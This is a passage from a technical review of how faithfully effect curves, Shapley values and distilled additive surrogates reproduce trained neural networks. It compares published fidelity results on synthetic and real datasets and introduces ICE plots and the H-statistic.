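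The drop in precision from the true function to the network reflects the explanation method as well as the network's error. It was 0.14 for Oh's method and 0.05 for k-SII on the same formulas and kind of network, so much of the larger drop must come from the method. Oh attributes the difference mainly to sampling noise, which competes with weak true interactions in formulas that have several interactions. This noise does little harm on the true function, where pairs that don't interact score exactly zero. On a network, those pairs have nonzero scores, and noise can push a false pair above a true one. A method can therefore do well on the true function and still have a weakness that appears only on a network.

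Averaging over the test rows removed these mistakes, and both methods then ranked the true pairs first for every formula. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic had a precision of 1.00 on the true functions but only 0.15 on the multilayer perceptrons, a problem that validation on true functions alone would have missed. The H-statistic measures the fraction of the variance in a pair's joint partial dependence that the two features' separate curves don't explain. It probably failed on the networks because it is a ratio. For two irrelevant features, the joint partial dependence of a trained network is tiny but not zero, and a spurious interaction can make up most of it.

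Miró-Nicolau and colleagues derive their ground truth from the network itself. They train a multilayer perceptron on three features that take values on a regular grid, lower one feature by one grid step, and record how much the network's output changes. Their test covers explanations of single predictions. An equivalent test for effect curves would be to compute the network's partial dependence from a very large sample of generated rows, then compare each method's curves with that and with the curves implied by the formula.

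## Whether the explanation describes the network or the data

When the curves explaining a network don't match the additive formula it was trained on, the error could lie in the network or in the explanation. Tan and colleagues used F₁, the additive part of their test function, to find out which. They generated 50,000 rows and trained a large network with two hidden layers of 512 units and a small one with a single hidden layer of eight. They also fitted an additive model of trees directly to the labels. The table gives root-mean-square errors against the labels.

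| Predictor | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Its tree surrogate | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Its summed partial dependence curves | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The additive model trained on the labels had an error of only 0.02, so additive trees can reproduce F₁ almost perfectly. The larger errors of the surrogates must therefore come from the networks they approximate.

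The plots for x₄ and x₆ support the view that the explanation describes the network rather than the data. The large network's curves mostly follow the formula but miss some of its more complex parts, and the small network's curves are further from it. Both networks learned from the same rows and labels, and the surrogates used the same fitting procedure, so curves that described the data would have been the same for both networks. Even the small network leaves only about 4% of the variance of F₁ unexplained, so a network can predict well and still have visibly wrong curves.

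### Why the surrogate was more accurate than the network

The large network's surrogate predicted the labels better than the network did. To see why, write F for the network and g for the surrogate, and split the network's error in two:

F − F₁ = (F − g) + (g − F₁)

The first bracket is the part of the network that the surrogate leaves out, and the second is the error in the curves. The second bracket is additive because both g and F₁ are. The best additive fit leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every additive function, so the mean squares of the two brackets add up to the network's mean squared error. The surrogate's fidelity error was 0.07, and

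0.07² + 0.12² = 0.0193, compared with 0.14² = 0.0196

About a quarter of the network's squared error came from interactions that the formula doesn't contain. The surrogate dropped these interactions, so it was more accurate than the network. The other three quarters came from errors in the network's curves, which the surrogate copied.

These figures come from two versions of the paper. The later one gives the surrogate's error of 0.12, and the earlier one gives fidelity errors of 0.07 for splines and 0.08 for trees. With 0.08, the squared errors sum to 0.0208, which still rounds to an error of 0.14. For the small network, the earlier version reports a fidelity error of 0.14 and a network error of 0.48. Combining 0.14 with the surrogate's error of 0.46 gives 0.48, which matches the earlier network error but not the later one of 0.46. The two versions may describe different training runs, and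 the split is only approximate.

A surrogate that reproduced the network perfectly would have the same accuracy, so a more accurate surrogate must have failed to reproduce part of the network's behavior. The fidelity error must be at least the gap between the surrogate's error and the network's, because the distance between two predictors is at least the difference between their distances from the labels. Here the gap is 0.02, well below the fidelity error of 0.07 or 0.08. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the surrogate reproduces the network, since two predictors can make different mistakes and still have the same error.

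When the true function contains interactions, as F₂ does, leaving them out usually makes the surrogate less accurate than the network.

### Accuracy and fidelity on real data

With real data there is no formula to compare against, but a surrogate can still be compared with a model of the same type trained on the labels. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, did this with linear surrogates. The paper defines a network's linearity score as the R² of the best linear function g against the network's output:

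λ = 1 − E[(F − g)²] / Var(F)

The linearity score is the additive share with every curve forced to be a straight line, so it can't exceed the additive share, but it can be much lower. Eshbaugh trained a network on x·sin(x) plus noise, which is additive because it has only one feature, and found a linearity score of about zero.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, but the surrogate predicted the actual costs poorly.

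| Model | R² on the costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate has a fidelity of 0.92, so it misses 8% of the network's behavior. Its low score of 0.67 on the costs doesn't make it unfaithful. A linear model trained on the costs should predict them at least as well as any other linear model, apart from sampling error, so the surrogate could at best have matched it. The model trained on the costs is therefore better for learning how costs depend on age or smoking, but learning what the network does requires the surrogate.

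Eshbaugh attributes the result to the nonlinear parts of the network, which the surrogate doesn't capture. That can't be the full explanation, because the linear model trained on the costs also lacks those parts and still scores 0.78. The further drop to 0.67 must come from errors in the surrogate's linear part.

If both linear models were exact least-squares fits, scored on the rows used to fit them, these errors would be the linear part of the network's error. They would account for 0.11 of the variance in costs, out of a total network error of 0.13. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems implausible for medical costs. Part of the gap is probably due to sampling or to how the surrogate was fitted, so the size of the drop is less reliable than its direction.

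Eshbaugh also trained a network on California homes from the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested it on the top 10%. The network's error rose from 0.519 in the middle group to 0.927 in the top group, while the surrogate's rose only from 0.718 to 0.841. The surrogate was therefore less accurate than the network in the middle group but more accurate in the top one. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both groups, so this measure of fidelity did not reflect the network's large loss of accuracy.

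### Checks with known changes

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the curves could be used to predict where a network would be more or less accurate. For the large network trained on F₁, they picked points where its curves differed from the formula, such as those with x₄, x₅ and x₇ at 0 and x₆ at 0.3. The network's error there was 0.17, compared with 0.14 overall. For the small network, they picked points where the curves matched the formula, and the error there was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall.

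If distillation had caused the mismatches, the large network should have been no less accurate at the first set of points. But the formula has sharp points at x₅ = 0 and x₇ = 0, which almost any network would fit poorly, so curves from a different network might have passed the same test. A stricter test would use points where the two networks' curves differ.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues used pneumonia records in which medical experts had divided continuous measurements, such as respiration rate, into intervals. They trained one network on the intervals and another on the original measurements, then fitted a surrogate to each network's outputs using the original measurements. The first network's surrogate had steps at the expected boundaries for both respiration rate and blood oxygen, although its inputs did not include the intervals.

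This is good evidence that the curves follow the network, because the patients and their outcomes were the same in both cases. The comparison also guards against mistaking the steps of a tree-based curve for steps in the network. The experiment doesn't test how the curves handle interactions, since an additive curve can reproduce a step in one feature exactly.

It also allows distortion within the intervals. When the other features stay fixed, the network's output can't change within an interval, so the partial dependence curve must be flat there. A surrogate's curve may still slope there if the exact measurement is correlated with something else the network uses.

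In the bicycle data, Tan and colleagues added 1.0 to the label of every row with humidity between 55 and 65, a large change compared with the network's usual error of 0.38. After they retrained the network, a bump appeared in the same range of the humidity curve. This shows that the change passed from the labels through the network to the curve. But it can't show whether the curve describes the network or the data, because an additive model trained directly on the altered labels should have a similar bump.

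They then doubled the labels of rows with temperatures between 15 and 18, without changing any features. This time a bump appeared in the curves for both temperature and "feeling temperature", two features with a correlation of 0.988. By contrast, humidity's strongest correlation with any other feature is 0.346.

The second bump may appear because the retrained network uses feeling temperature to detect the affected rows, in which case the curve describes the network correctly. Or the network may use only temperature, and the surrogate may have divided the effect between the two features. One could test this by doubling the trained network's outputs whenever the temperature is between 15 and 18, without retraining it. Any new bump for feeling temperature would then come from the surrogate.

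Tan and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't analyse the curves of correlated features independently.

### Two networks that agree on the data

Suppose one network computes F = x₁ and another computes F = x₂. The features are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.988, like that of the two temperatures. The networks give nearly the same output on almost every real row.

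The earlier sections use marginal Shapley values, which fill in the missing features from all rows of the dataset. Conditional Shapley values use only rows that match the known features. The table shows the slopes each method's curves would have with unlimited data.

| Method | Slopes for x₁ and x₂ when F = x₁ | Slopes for x₁ and x₂ when F = x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
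| Averaged marginal Shapley values | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Averaged conditional Shapley values | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.51 |
| Distilled surrogate, if the fit is exact | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

In practice, distillation barely distinguishes the two networks. When F = x₁, a surrogate that uses only x₂ still has an R² of 97.6%, and one that divides the effect equally between x₁ and x₂ has an R² of 99.4%. An algorithm that updates the features in turn may well divide the effect almost equally for both networks.

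Partial dependence tells the networks apart by running them on inputs such as x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, which practically never occur.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should distinguish between two such networks. Most of the debate concerns Shapley values, but the arguments also apply to effect curves.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the explanation should describe the network. In their example, F = x₁, and the binary features x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Conditional Shapley values give x₂ half of the credit, although F does not depend on it, while marginal Shapley values give it none. They argue that a model's inputs are the causes of its output, whatever the causal relations between the features in the world. To measure the effect of one input, we should therefore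 set it and leave the others at their natural distribution. For a single feature, this is exactly partial dependence.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue against marginal methods because they evaluate a model on unrealistic inputs, for which it was never trained. In one test, they trained models to detect outliers whose first five features broke the usual correlations. Marginal Shapley values failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise, and in two thirds when it had the most. The marginal method combines values from different rows, which also breaks correlations and so creates additional outliers.

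Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to depend less on the input for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar. They see this as hidden bias. The second network may indeed not use the input for sex, but a marginal value of zero doesn't show that it treats men and women alike, because other features can carry the same information.

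A more serious problem arises when a model does use the sensitive feature. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work on models that, on realistic inputs, relied only on a feature such as race. The researchers changed the models' behaviour on unrealistic inputs, which reduced that feature's marginal Shapley value to zero, so the explanation was wrong about how the model treats real people. Partial dependence can be manipulated in the same way because it also averages over unrealistic inputs, but a surrogate fitted only to real rows can't.

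Conditional explanations have the opposite limitation. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the optimal predictor, its conditional Shapley values come to depend only on how the features predict the label. This is useful for studying the data, but all optimal models get the same explanation, even if they use different inputs.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. Their example of when to explain the model is a person who was refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages. The predicted risk fell much more when they ranked features by marginal Shapley values. This result was almost guaranteed, because the test changes the model's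 inputs one at a time and marginal values measure the effect of such changes.

One example of explaining the data is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model didn't use. But marginal values also improved when the researchers trained a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours. So if the goal is to learn about the data, it may be easier to change the model than the explanation.

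Both examples use linear models, so they don't show how interactions would affect the choice.

### How much two accurate models can differ

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that the conditional Shapley values of two models can't differ by more, on average over the data, than the models' predictions do. Marginal Shapley values have no such limit when features are strongly dependent.

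They also found the effect in trained models. The true function was 3x₂x₃, and x₁ was nearly a function of x₂. Two kinds of boosted tree model, trained on the same 25,000 rows, made similar predictions, but one did not use x₁ and the other used it heavily. The marginal Shapley values for x₁ differed by 0.181, while the predictions differed by 0.09.

The marginal values may have been right, because the two models used x₁ differently. The difference would matter if x₁ and x₂ were readings from two sensors and one of them failed. But a scientist could not learn from either explanation alone whether x₁ affects the outcome. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* makes the general point that many models can fit the same data about equally well, and an explanation of one of them reflects only one possible relationship.

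Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest treating strongly dependent features as a group. When they calculated one Shapley value for x₁ and x₂ together, the difference between the models fell to 0.052. The equivalent for effect curves would be a joint plot for temperature and feeling temperature. This plot would no longer show which of the two the network uses, but it would be much less sensitive to small differences in training.

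### Where distillation fits

Distillation belongs partly to each side. Like conditional methods, it uses only real rows, but it fits all the curves together, so it can give a feature a steep curve even if the feature is unrelated to the outcome.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a case where this would happen. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus a disturbance, and x₂ is the disturbance alone. A network can recover the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂. If the signal and the disturbance are independent, x₂ alone carries no information about the signal, and its conditional mean curve is flat. The surrogate and partial dependence both give x₂ a slope of −1. That slope correctly describes the network, which needs x₂ to cancel the disturbance, but it does not mean that the signal tends to be lower when x₂ is high.

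The debate over conditional Shapley values continues. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for computing them, says a model's outputs for implausible combinations of feature values have little practical relevance. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. But *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that conditional methods inherit any errors in the estimated distribution of the missing features.

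*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) treats the two sides as answering different questions. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the model's output, and predictively irrelevant if the best model without it is just as accurate. If a network uses temperature and ignores feeling temperature, then feeling temperature is functionally irrelevant to that network. But temperature may be almost predictively irrelevant, because a new network could use feeling temperature instead and lose very little accuracy.

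## Measuring how much of a network the curves reproduce on real data

With real data, nobody knows what the correct curves look like, but anyone can check whether the curves add up to the network's predictions. The check treats the explanation as a predictor:

1. Compute the curves from the training rows.
2. For each held-out row, read off the height of every centred curve at that row's feature values.
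3. Add the heights to the network's mean output.
4. Compare the total with the network's actual output for the row.

Selbæk and Hammer adjust only the constant. A flexible model that took the curve heights as input might relearn interactions that the curves don't contain, and these would be wrongly counted as part of the explanation.

With Shapley values, the check has to use the averaged curves, not the contributions for individual rows. Those contributions add up to the network's output by definition, however that output is divided among the features. On a dataset of loans, the individual Shapley values that Tan and colleagues computed had an error of 1.99 against the labels, close to the network's 1.91, while the averaged curves had an error of 5.10. Selbæk and Hammer similarly warn against predicting a new row by interpolating between the Shapley totals of nearby rows. Made-up contributions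 with the same totals would give the same predictions.

### Error, R² and ranking

Root-mean-square error is in the units of the network's output, so it is easy to interpret for one network but hard to compare across datasets. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the network's output. A root-mean-square error of 1 gives an R² of 96% if the output has a standard deviation of 5, but only 31% if the standard deviation is 1.2. R² is zero for a predictor that always gives the network's mean output, and it has no lower limit.

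A surrogate with a high R² can still make errors that matter. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model built surrogates of 32 clinical models. The neural networks were the hardest to reproduce. Their surrogates had an average R² of 0.941, but the surrogates' log-odds differed from the networks' by 0.269 on average, enough to change the odds by a factor of 1.31.

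Classification studies often report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" row gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" row. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a network gives four patients log-odds of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and an explanation gives them −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The order is the same, so the AUC is the same whichever patients have the outcome. But the explanation's R² against the network's log-odds is only 19%, and it gives the last patient a risk of 57%, compared with the network's 95%.

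On the Magic data, the gradient curves for the small network had a very large fidelity error of 35.40, but their AUC was 84.5%, almost the same as the 85.1% for partial dependence. The AUCs are close because a few extreme predictions change the order of only a few pairs of rows.

### Five datasets

Tan and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets: bicycle rentals, risk scores from an online lender, the Magic data, pneumonia records, and credit data from a 2018 challenge run by the scoring company FICO. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each explanation against the outputs of a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. For the last three datasets, the outputs are log-odds.

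| Dataset | Tree surrogate | Spline surrogate | Partial dependence | Averaged Shapley values | Gradient curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Loans | 1.74 | 1.71 | 3.85 | 4.83 | 5.93 |
| Magic | 1.78 | 1.75 | 3.17 | 2.15 | 2.93 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Credit | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The surrogates have the lowest error on every dataset, as expected, since they are the only explanations fitted to the network's outputs. The next table gives accuracy against the labels, measured by root-mean-square error for bicycles and loans and by AUC in percent for the others.

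| Dataset | Network | Tree surrogate | Spline surrogate | Partial dependence | Averaged Shapley values | Gradient curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles (error) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Loans (error) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 4.31 | 5.10 | 6.04 |
| Magic (AUC) | 94.06 | 90.75 | 90.58 | 82.78 | 88.98 | 80.95 |
| Pneumonia (AUC) | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.12 | 82.15 | 82.31 | 81.88 |
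| Credit (AUC) | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.51 | 79.47 | 79.36 | 79.28 |

The pneumonia results show that AUC is a poor measure of fidelity. Averaged Shapley values have the highest AUC, higher even than the network's, but their squared error against the network is about 70% larger than the tree surrogate's.

The bicycle results are poor for a different reason from the loan results. On the bicycle data, partial dependence is almost as good as the surrogates, and all the methods miss a lot. The likely cause is interactions that additive curves cannot express, since adding terms for pairs of features cuts the surrogate's error on the labels from 0.98 to 0.60. These interactions are mostly real. The part of the network that the tree surrogate leaves out has a mean square of 0.92², or 0.85, and leaving it out raises the squared error on the labels by 0.98² − 0.38², or 0.82. If that part were spurious,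 leaving it out would have lowered the error.

### Why the loan and credit results differ

On the loan data, partial dependence has a squared error of 14.8 and the spline surrogate has 2.9. The best additive function has an error no larger than the surrogate's, so pure interactions account for at most a fifth of partial dependence's error. The rest arises because the partial dependence curves are not the best additive curves for these rows.

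The partial dependence curves for the loan data must have had the wrong heights or slopes. Tan and colleagues say that partial dependence loses fidelity because its curves are too smooth, but that can't be the main reason here. In their revised paper, they also fitted a sparse linear surrogate, whose curves are straight lines and therefore as smooth as possible. Its error on the loan labels was 3.45, compared with 4.31 for partial dependence.

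The results for their small network suggest why. These are the errors on the loan labels:

| Predictor | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 2.71 | 1.91 |
| Tree surrogate | 2.82 | 2.35 |
| Partial dependence | 3.00 | 4.31 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 2.87 | 5.10 |
| Gradient curves | 2.84 | 6.04 |

The large network is more accurate, but its partial dependence, Shapley and gradient curves are much less accurate. Both networks learned from the same data, so correlation between features can't explain the difference by itself. The cause is probably that correlation combined with the large network's flexibility. Partial dependence and Shapley values run the network on unrealistic combinations of features, where a flexible network's outputs can be far off. The large network may also have learned interactions between correlated features. An additive surrogate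 can partly imitate these interactions, but partial dependence can't. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Centring may also have contributed. If Tan and colleagues subtracted the average over a feature's values and not over the rows, as their formula implies, every loan prediction could be off by the same amount. This wouldn't explain partial dependence's low AUC on Magic, though, because adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the AUC.

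On the credit data, all the methods agree because the network is close to additive. Tan and colleagues note that many of its curves are almost straight, and even the sparse linear surrogate has an AUC of 79.16%. When a function is linear, partial dependence recovers the right slope however strongly the features are correlated. An error of 0.15 in log-odds is also small in absolute terms, since it would change a probability of 50% to about 54%, whereas the error of 1.78 on Magic would change it to 86%.

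Tan and colleagues don't give the variance of the networks' outputs, so these errors can't be converted to R². The tables therefore show which method is best on each dataset, but not what fraction of that variance the curves reproduce.

### Thirteen datasets

Selbæk and Hammer report R² for 13 datasets of 270 to 8,192 rows. They trained four kinds of model on 20 random splits of each dataset and scored the unfitted sum of the curves on held-out rows.

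They also included LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs on slightly altered copies of the row. They calculated each feature's contribution by multiplying its local slope by the difference between its value and its mean, then averaged these contributions in bins, as they did for Shapley values.

The table gives average R² against the model's outputs. Refitting means choosing the best multiplier for each curve on the training rows. The last row is a control that uses no explanation method. Its curves are the model's average output in each bin of a feature.

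| Source of the curves | Unfitted, all models | Refitted, all models | Refitted, multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.816 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.816 |
| Averaged Shapley values (SHAP) | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.837 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | not reported |
| Average output in each bin | not reported | 0.781 | 0.788 |

Without refitting, averaged Shapley values beat partial dependence by 0.096 overall and on 12 of the 13 datasets. Refitting cut the lead to 0.018, so most of it came from the heights of the partial dependence curves, not their shapes. LIME improved the most with refitting. Its local models shrink their slopes towards zero, which makes the curves too flat, and refitting stretches them again.

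The control did worse than partial dependence, accumulated local effects and averaged Shapley values. Selbæk and Hammer conclude from this that Shapley values do better because of the contributions, not the averaging. The control shows that averaging isn't enough by itself, but it may still be part of the advantage, as it was for the product of two correlated features.

The control's R² was also only 0.024 lower than that of partial dependence. Plots of the model's average output, which mix each feature's effect with those of correlated features, can therefore reach almost the same R² after rescaling. A small difference in R² is weak evidence that one set of curves describes how the network uses each feature better than another set does.

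The average for partial dependence would have been lower if Selbæk and Hammer had kept a fourteenth dataset, magic_telescope, which appears to be the same Magic data that Tan and colleagues used. They removed it because partial dependence did far worse than predicting the mean for one model, a support vector machine, and this result dominated every average. They acknowledge that removing the dataset also removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. R² has no lower limit, so one very poor result can greatly lower an average. For example, twelve datasets with an R² of 0.8 and one with −5 have an average of 0.35 and a median of 0.8.

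The fidelity comparison also lacks a distilled surrogate, so it doesn't show how close any of these methods came to the best additive fit.

### Damaged explanations

A fidelity score should get worse when the explanation is damaged. Selbæk and Hammer tested this by shuffling the heights of each curve along its feature's range, so that the curve kept the same heights but no longer matched them to the right feature values. The average R² fell from 0.702 to −0.654 for partial dependence, from 0.713 to −0.741 for accumulated local effects, from 0.798 to −0.416 for Shapley values and from 0.540 to −0.218 for LIME.

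The scores are negative because a shuffled curve still varies but is unrelated to the output, so its variance adds to the error. LIME's score fell the least because its curves are flatter and add less error when they are wrong. A small fall therefore doesn't mean that an explanation reproduced little of the network before shuffling.

They then compared R² with five established measures of explanation quality:

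- **Faithfulness correlation** replaces random sets of features with their averages and checks whether the output changes most when the explanation gives those features large contributions.
- **Infidelity** makes small random changes to a row and compares the change in output with the change the contributions imply.
- **Max-sensitivity** measures how much the explanation changes when the row changes slightly.
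- **Complexity** and **sparseness** measure how far the contributions are concentrated in a few features.

For each measure, the table shows how often the intact explanation scored better than a damaged one. Chance is 0.5. The noise level is given relative to the standard deviation of each curve's heights.

| Measure | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
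| R² against the model | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

The shuffled explanation usually scored better than the intact one on infidelity. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because infidelity mainly tests the size of the contributions, which shuffling preserves. On complexity and sparseness, damaged explanations scored better than intact ones at every level of damage. Noise tends to make a few contributions larger than the rest, which improves both scores. Neither measure was designed to test faithfulness, but people who see them listed beside faithfulness measures may assume that a better score means a better explanation.

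Max-sensitivity did well in this test, but probably because noise and shuffling make curves jagged. Completely flat curves would get a perfect score for any network, since they never change. Selbæk and Hammer also point out that damaging the curves may favour their own measure, R², which is computed directly from the curves. R² did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and they don't claim it is better.

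### When the additive share is not a ceiling

When features are independent, the partial dependence curves are the best additive fit, so their R² is the largest share of the network's output variance that an additive explanation can reproduce. Selbæk and Hammer use this R² as a reference for the other methods. On their real data, 48% of the other methods' scores were higher than this R², so it was not the maximum there.

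Because real features are correlated, the sum of the partial dependence curves may not be the additive function that best fits the network. Its R² is still a lower limit on the additive share, since the best additive function must do at least as well. The same is true of any additive explanation, so the best available lower limit is the highest R² that any of them reaches on plenty of held-out data. A distilled surrogate will usually provide it.

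Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, had defined a closely related measure called interaction strength. It is the mean squared error of the summed accumulated local effects curves, divided by the variance of the model's output:

interaction strength = E[(F − g)²] / Var(F) = 1 − R²

The main differences are that Molnar and colleagues use accumulated local effects instead of partial dependence and compute the measure on the data used to build the curves instead of held-out rows. These differences disappear with independent features and unlimited data.

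When features are correlated, the measured interaction strength depends heavily on the choice of curves. For a network that computes x₁x₂, with normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.5, the interaction strength is 1.00 with partial dependence curves, 0.45 with accumulated local effects and 0.36 with the best additive fit. Only the last figure is the share of pure interactions. A value of zero is more reliable, because it means the curves reproduce the model exactly on the data.

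Molnar and colleagues use interaction strength to choose between models. On a dataset of abalone, a support vector machine and a random forest had the same mean squared error of 4.6, but their interaction strengths were 0.12 and 0.30, respectively. Curves would therefore describe the support vector machine more fully, with no loss of accuracy. On wine quality, choosing a model with weaker interactions meant accepting a larger error. The most accurate model had an interaction strength of 0.64 and a mean absolute error of 0.41, while the most accurate model with a strength of at most 0.2 had an error of 0.52.

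The two most accurate kinds of bicycle model that Molnar and colleagues trained had interaction strengths of only 0.04 to 0.06, although Tan and colleagues found large interactions in bicycle data. The two results are compatible because Molnar and colleagues used 731 daily totals, which have no feature for the hour of the day, so models of them can't contain any interaction that involves the hour.

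### What an average score can hide

Suppose a network predicts the change in a patient's health from a treatment, coded as x = 1 if the patient receives it and x = −1 if not. The output is x for 95% of patients and −x for the other 5%, who have a rare condition. Half of each group receives the treatment. The curve for the treatment has a slope of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the curve for the condition is flat.

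| Patients | Network's output if treated | Prediction from the curves if treated | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the condition (95%) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| With the condition (5%) | −1 | 0.9 | 3.61 | −2.61 |
| All | 0.9 on average | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The overall R² of 0.81 is higher than the average of any unfitted method in the 13-dataset comparison. But the curves get the direction of the effect wrong for every patient with the condition, and this small group accounts for 95% of the total squared error. If only 1% of patients had the condition, the R² would be 0.96, but the curves would be just as wrong for those patients.

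Calculating fidelity separately for each group reveals the problem, but only if the right group is checked. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the largest difference between any group's fidelity and the average. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured such gaps for additive surrogates and small decision trees, and found differences in accuracy of up to 13.5%. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority, so checking only the smallest groups isn't enough.

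The score can also be high even when the curve is flat for a feature that affects the output in every row. Suppose a network computes 3x₁ + x₂x₃, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The curves for x₂ and x₃ are flat because their effects average to zero, but the R² is 90% because x₁ accounts for most of the variance. Switching x₂ changes the output by 2 in every row, a third of the effect of switching x₁.

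Even in the credit network, where fidelity was best, a feature's effect can differ between rows. Tan and colleagues noticed that the network's predictions rose with the number of months since a person last opened a credit account, although regulators and lenders would expect them to fall. All the explanation methods showed the same rising curve. When the researchers varied this feature directly in each row, the prediction rose for 70% of the rows, so the curve was misleading for the rest.

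It can help to look at the spread of the errors as well as their average. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) found that ranking features by their average absolute Shapley value can miss behaviour present in only part of the data. The paper suggests also looking at the range of each feature's Shapley values, which shows whether the feature has a large influence on at least some rows. For effect curves, the equivalent would be to plot the errors of individual rows against each feature. In the treatment example, the errors would be small for most patients and very large for those with the condition.

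Held-out rows usually come from the same population as the training rows, so a high R² on them doesn't show how well the curves would describe the network on a different population. For example, the surrogate of x₁x₂ fitted to correlated features did worse than predicting the mean once the features were independent. Before relying on the curves for a new hospital or a later year, someone would need to run the network on rows from that hospital or year and score the curves against its outputs. They don't need labels for this, so they can do it before anyone knows whether the network's predictions are correct.

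## Finding and showing the interactions that the curves leave out

A fidelity score measures how much of a network's output the effect curves miss, but it doesn't show which features are responsible. Some methods locate the missing interactions, and others add them to the explanation, either with plots for pairs of features or with separate curves for different parts of the data.

### One line for each row

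Interactions disappear from a partial dependence curve because it averages over rows. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) proposes individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which have one line per row. Each line shows how the network's output for that row changes as one feature varies and the others keep their observed values. The average of the lines is the partial dependence curve.

If a feature doesn't interact with any other, raising it changes the output by the same amount in every row, so the lines are parallel. In the earlier three-row example, where the network computes 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the lines for x₁ have a slope of 2 in rows A and C and a slope of 5 in row B. The partial dependence curve has a slope of 3, which matches none of the rows.

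Lines that start at different heights are hard to compare. A centred ICE plot therefore subtracts from each line its value at a common starting point, and a derivative ICE plot shows the slopes. For a categorical feature, whose values have no natural order, one can instead check whether switching from one category to another changes the output by the same amount in every row.

ICE lines that aren't parallel show that a feature interacts, but not which features it interacts with. Colouring the lines by a second feature can help, since the colours separate if that feature is responsible. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that ICE plots share partial dependence's problem with correlated features, so some of the spread between lines may come from combinations of feature values that never occur.

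### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu measure the interaction between a chosen pair of features with a single number. It uses joint partial dependence, PDⱼₖ, which is the average output when features j and k are both set to chosen values in every row. If the two features don't interact, the centred joint partial dependence equals the sum of the two centred curves. The H-statistic expresses the departure from that sum as a fraction of the pair's joint variation:

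H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾, xₖ⁽ⁱ⁾) − PDⱼ(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − PDₖ(xₖ⁽ⁱ⁾)]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾, xₖ⁽ⁱ⁾)²

The sums run over the rows, and all three functions are centred.

With only two features, the joint partial dependence is the network's own output, so the three-row example gives:

| Row | Centred output | Sum of centred curves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | −4 | −5 | 1 |
| B (1, 3) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
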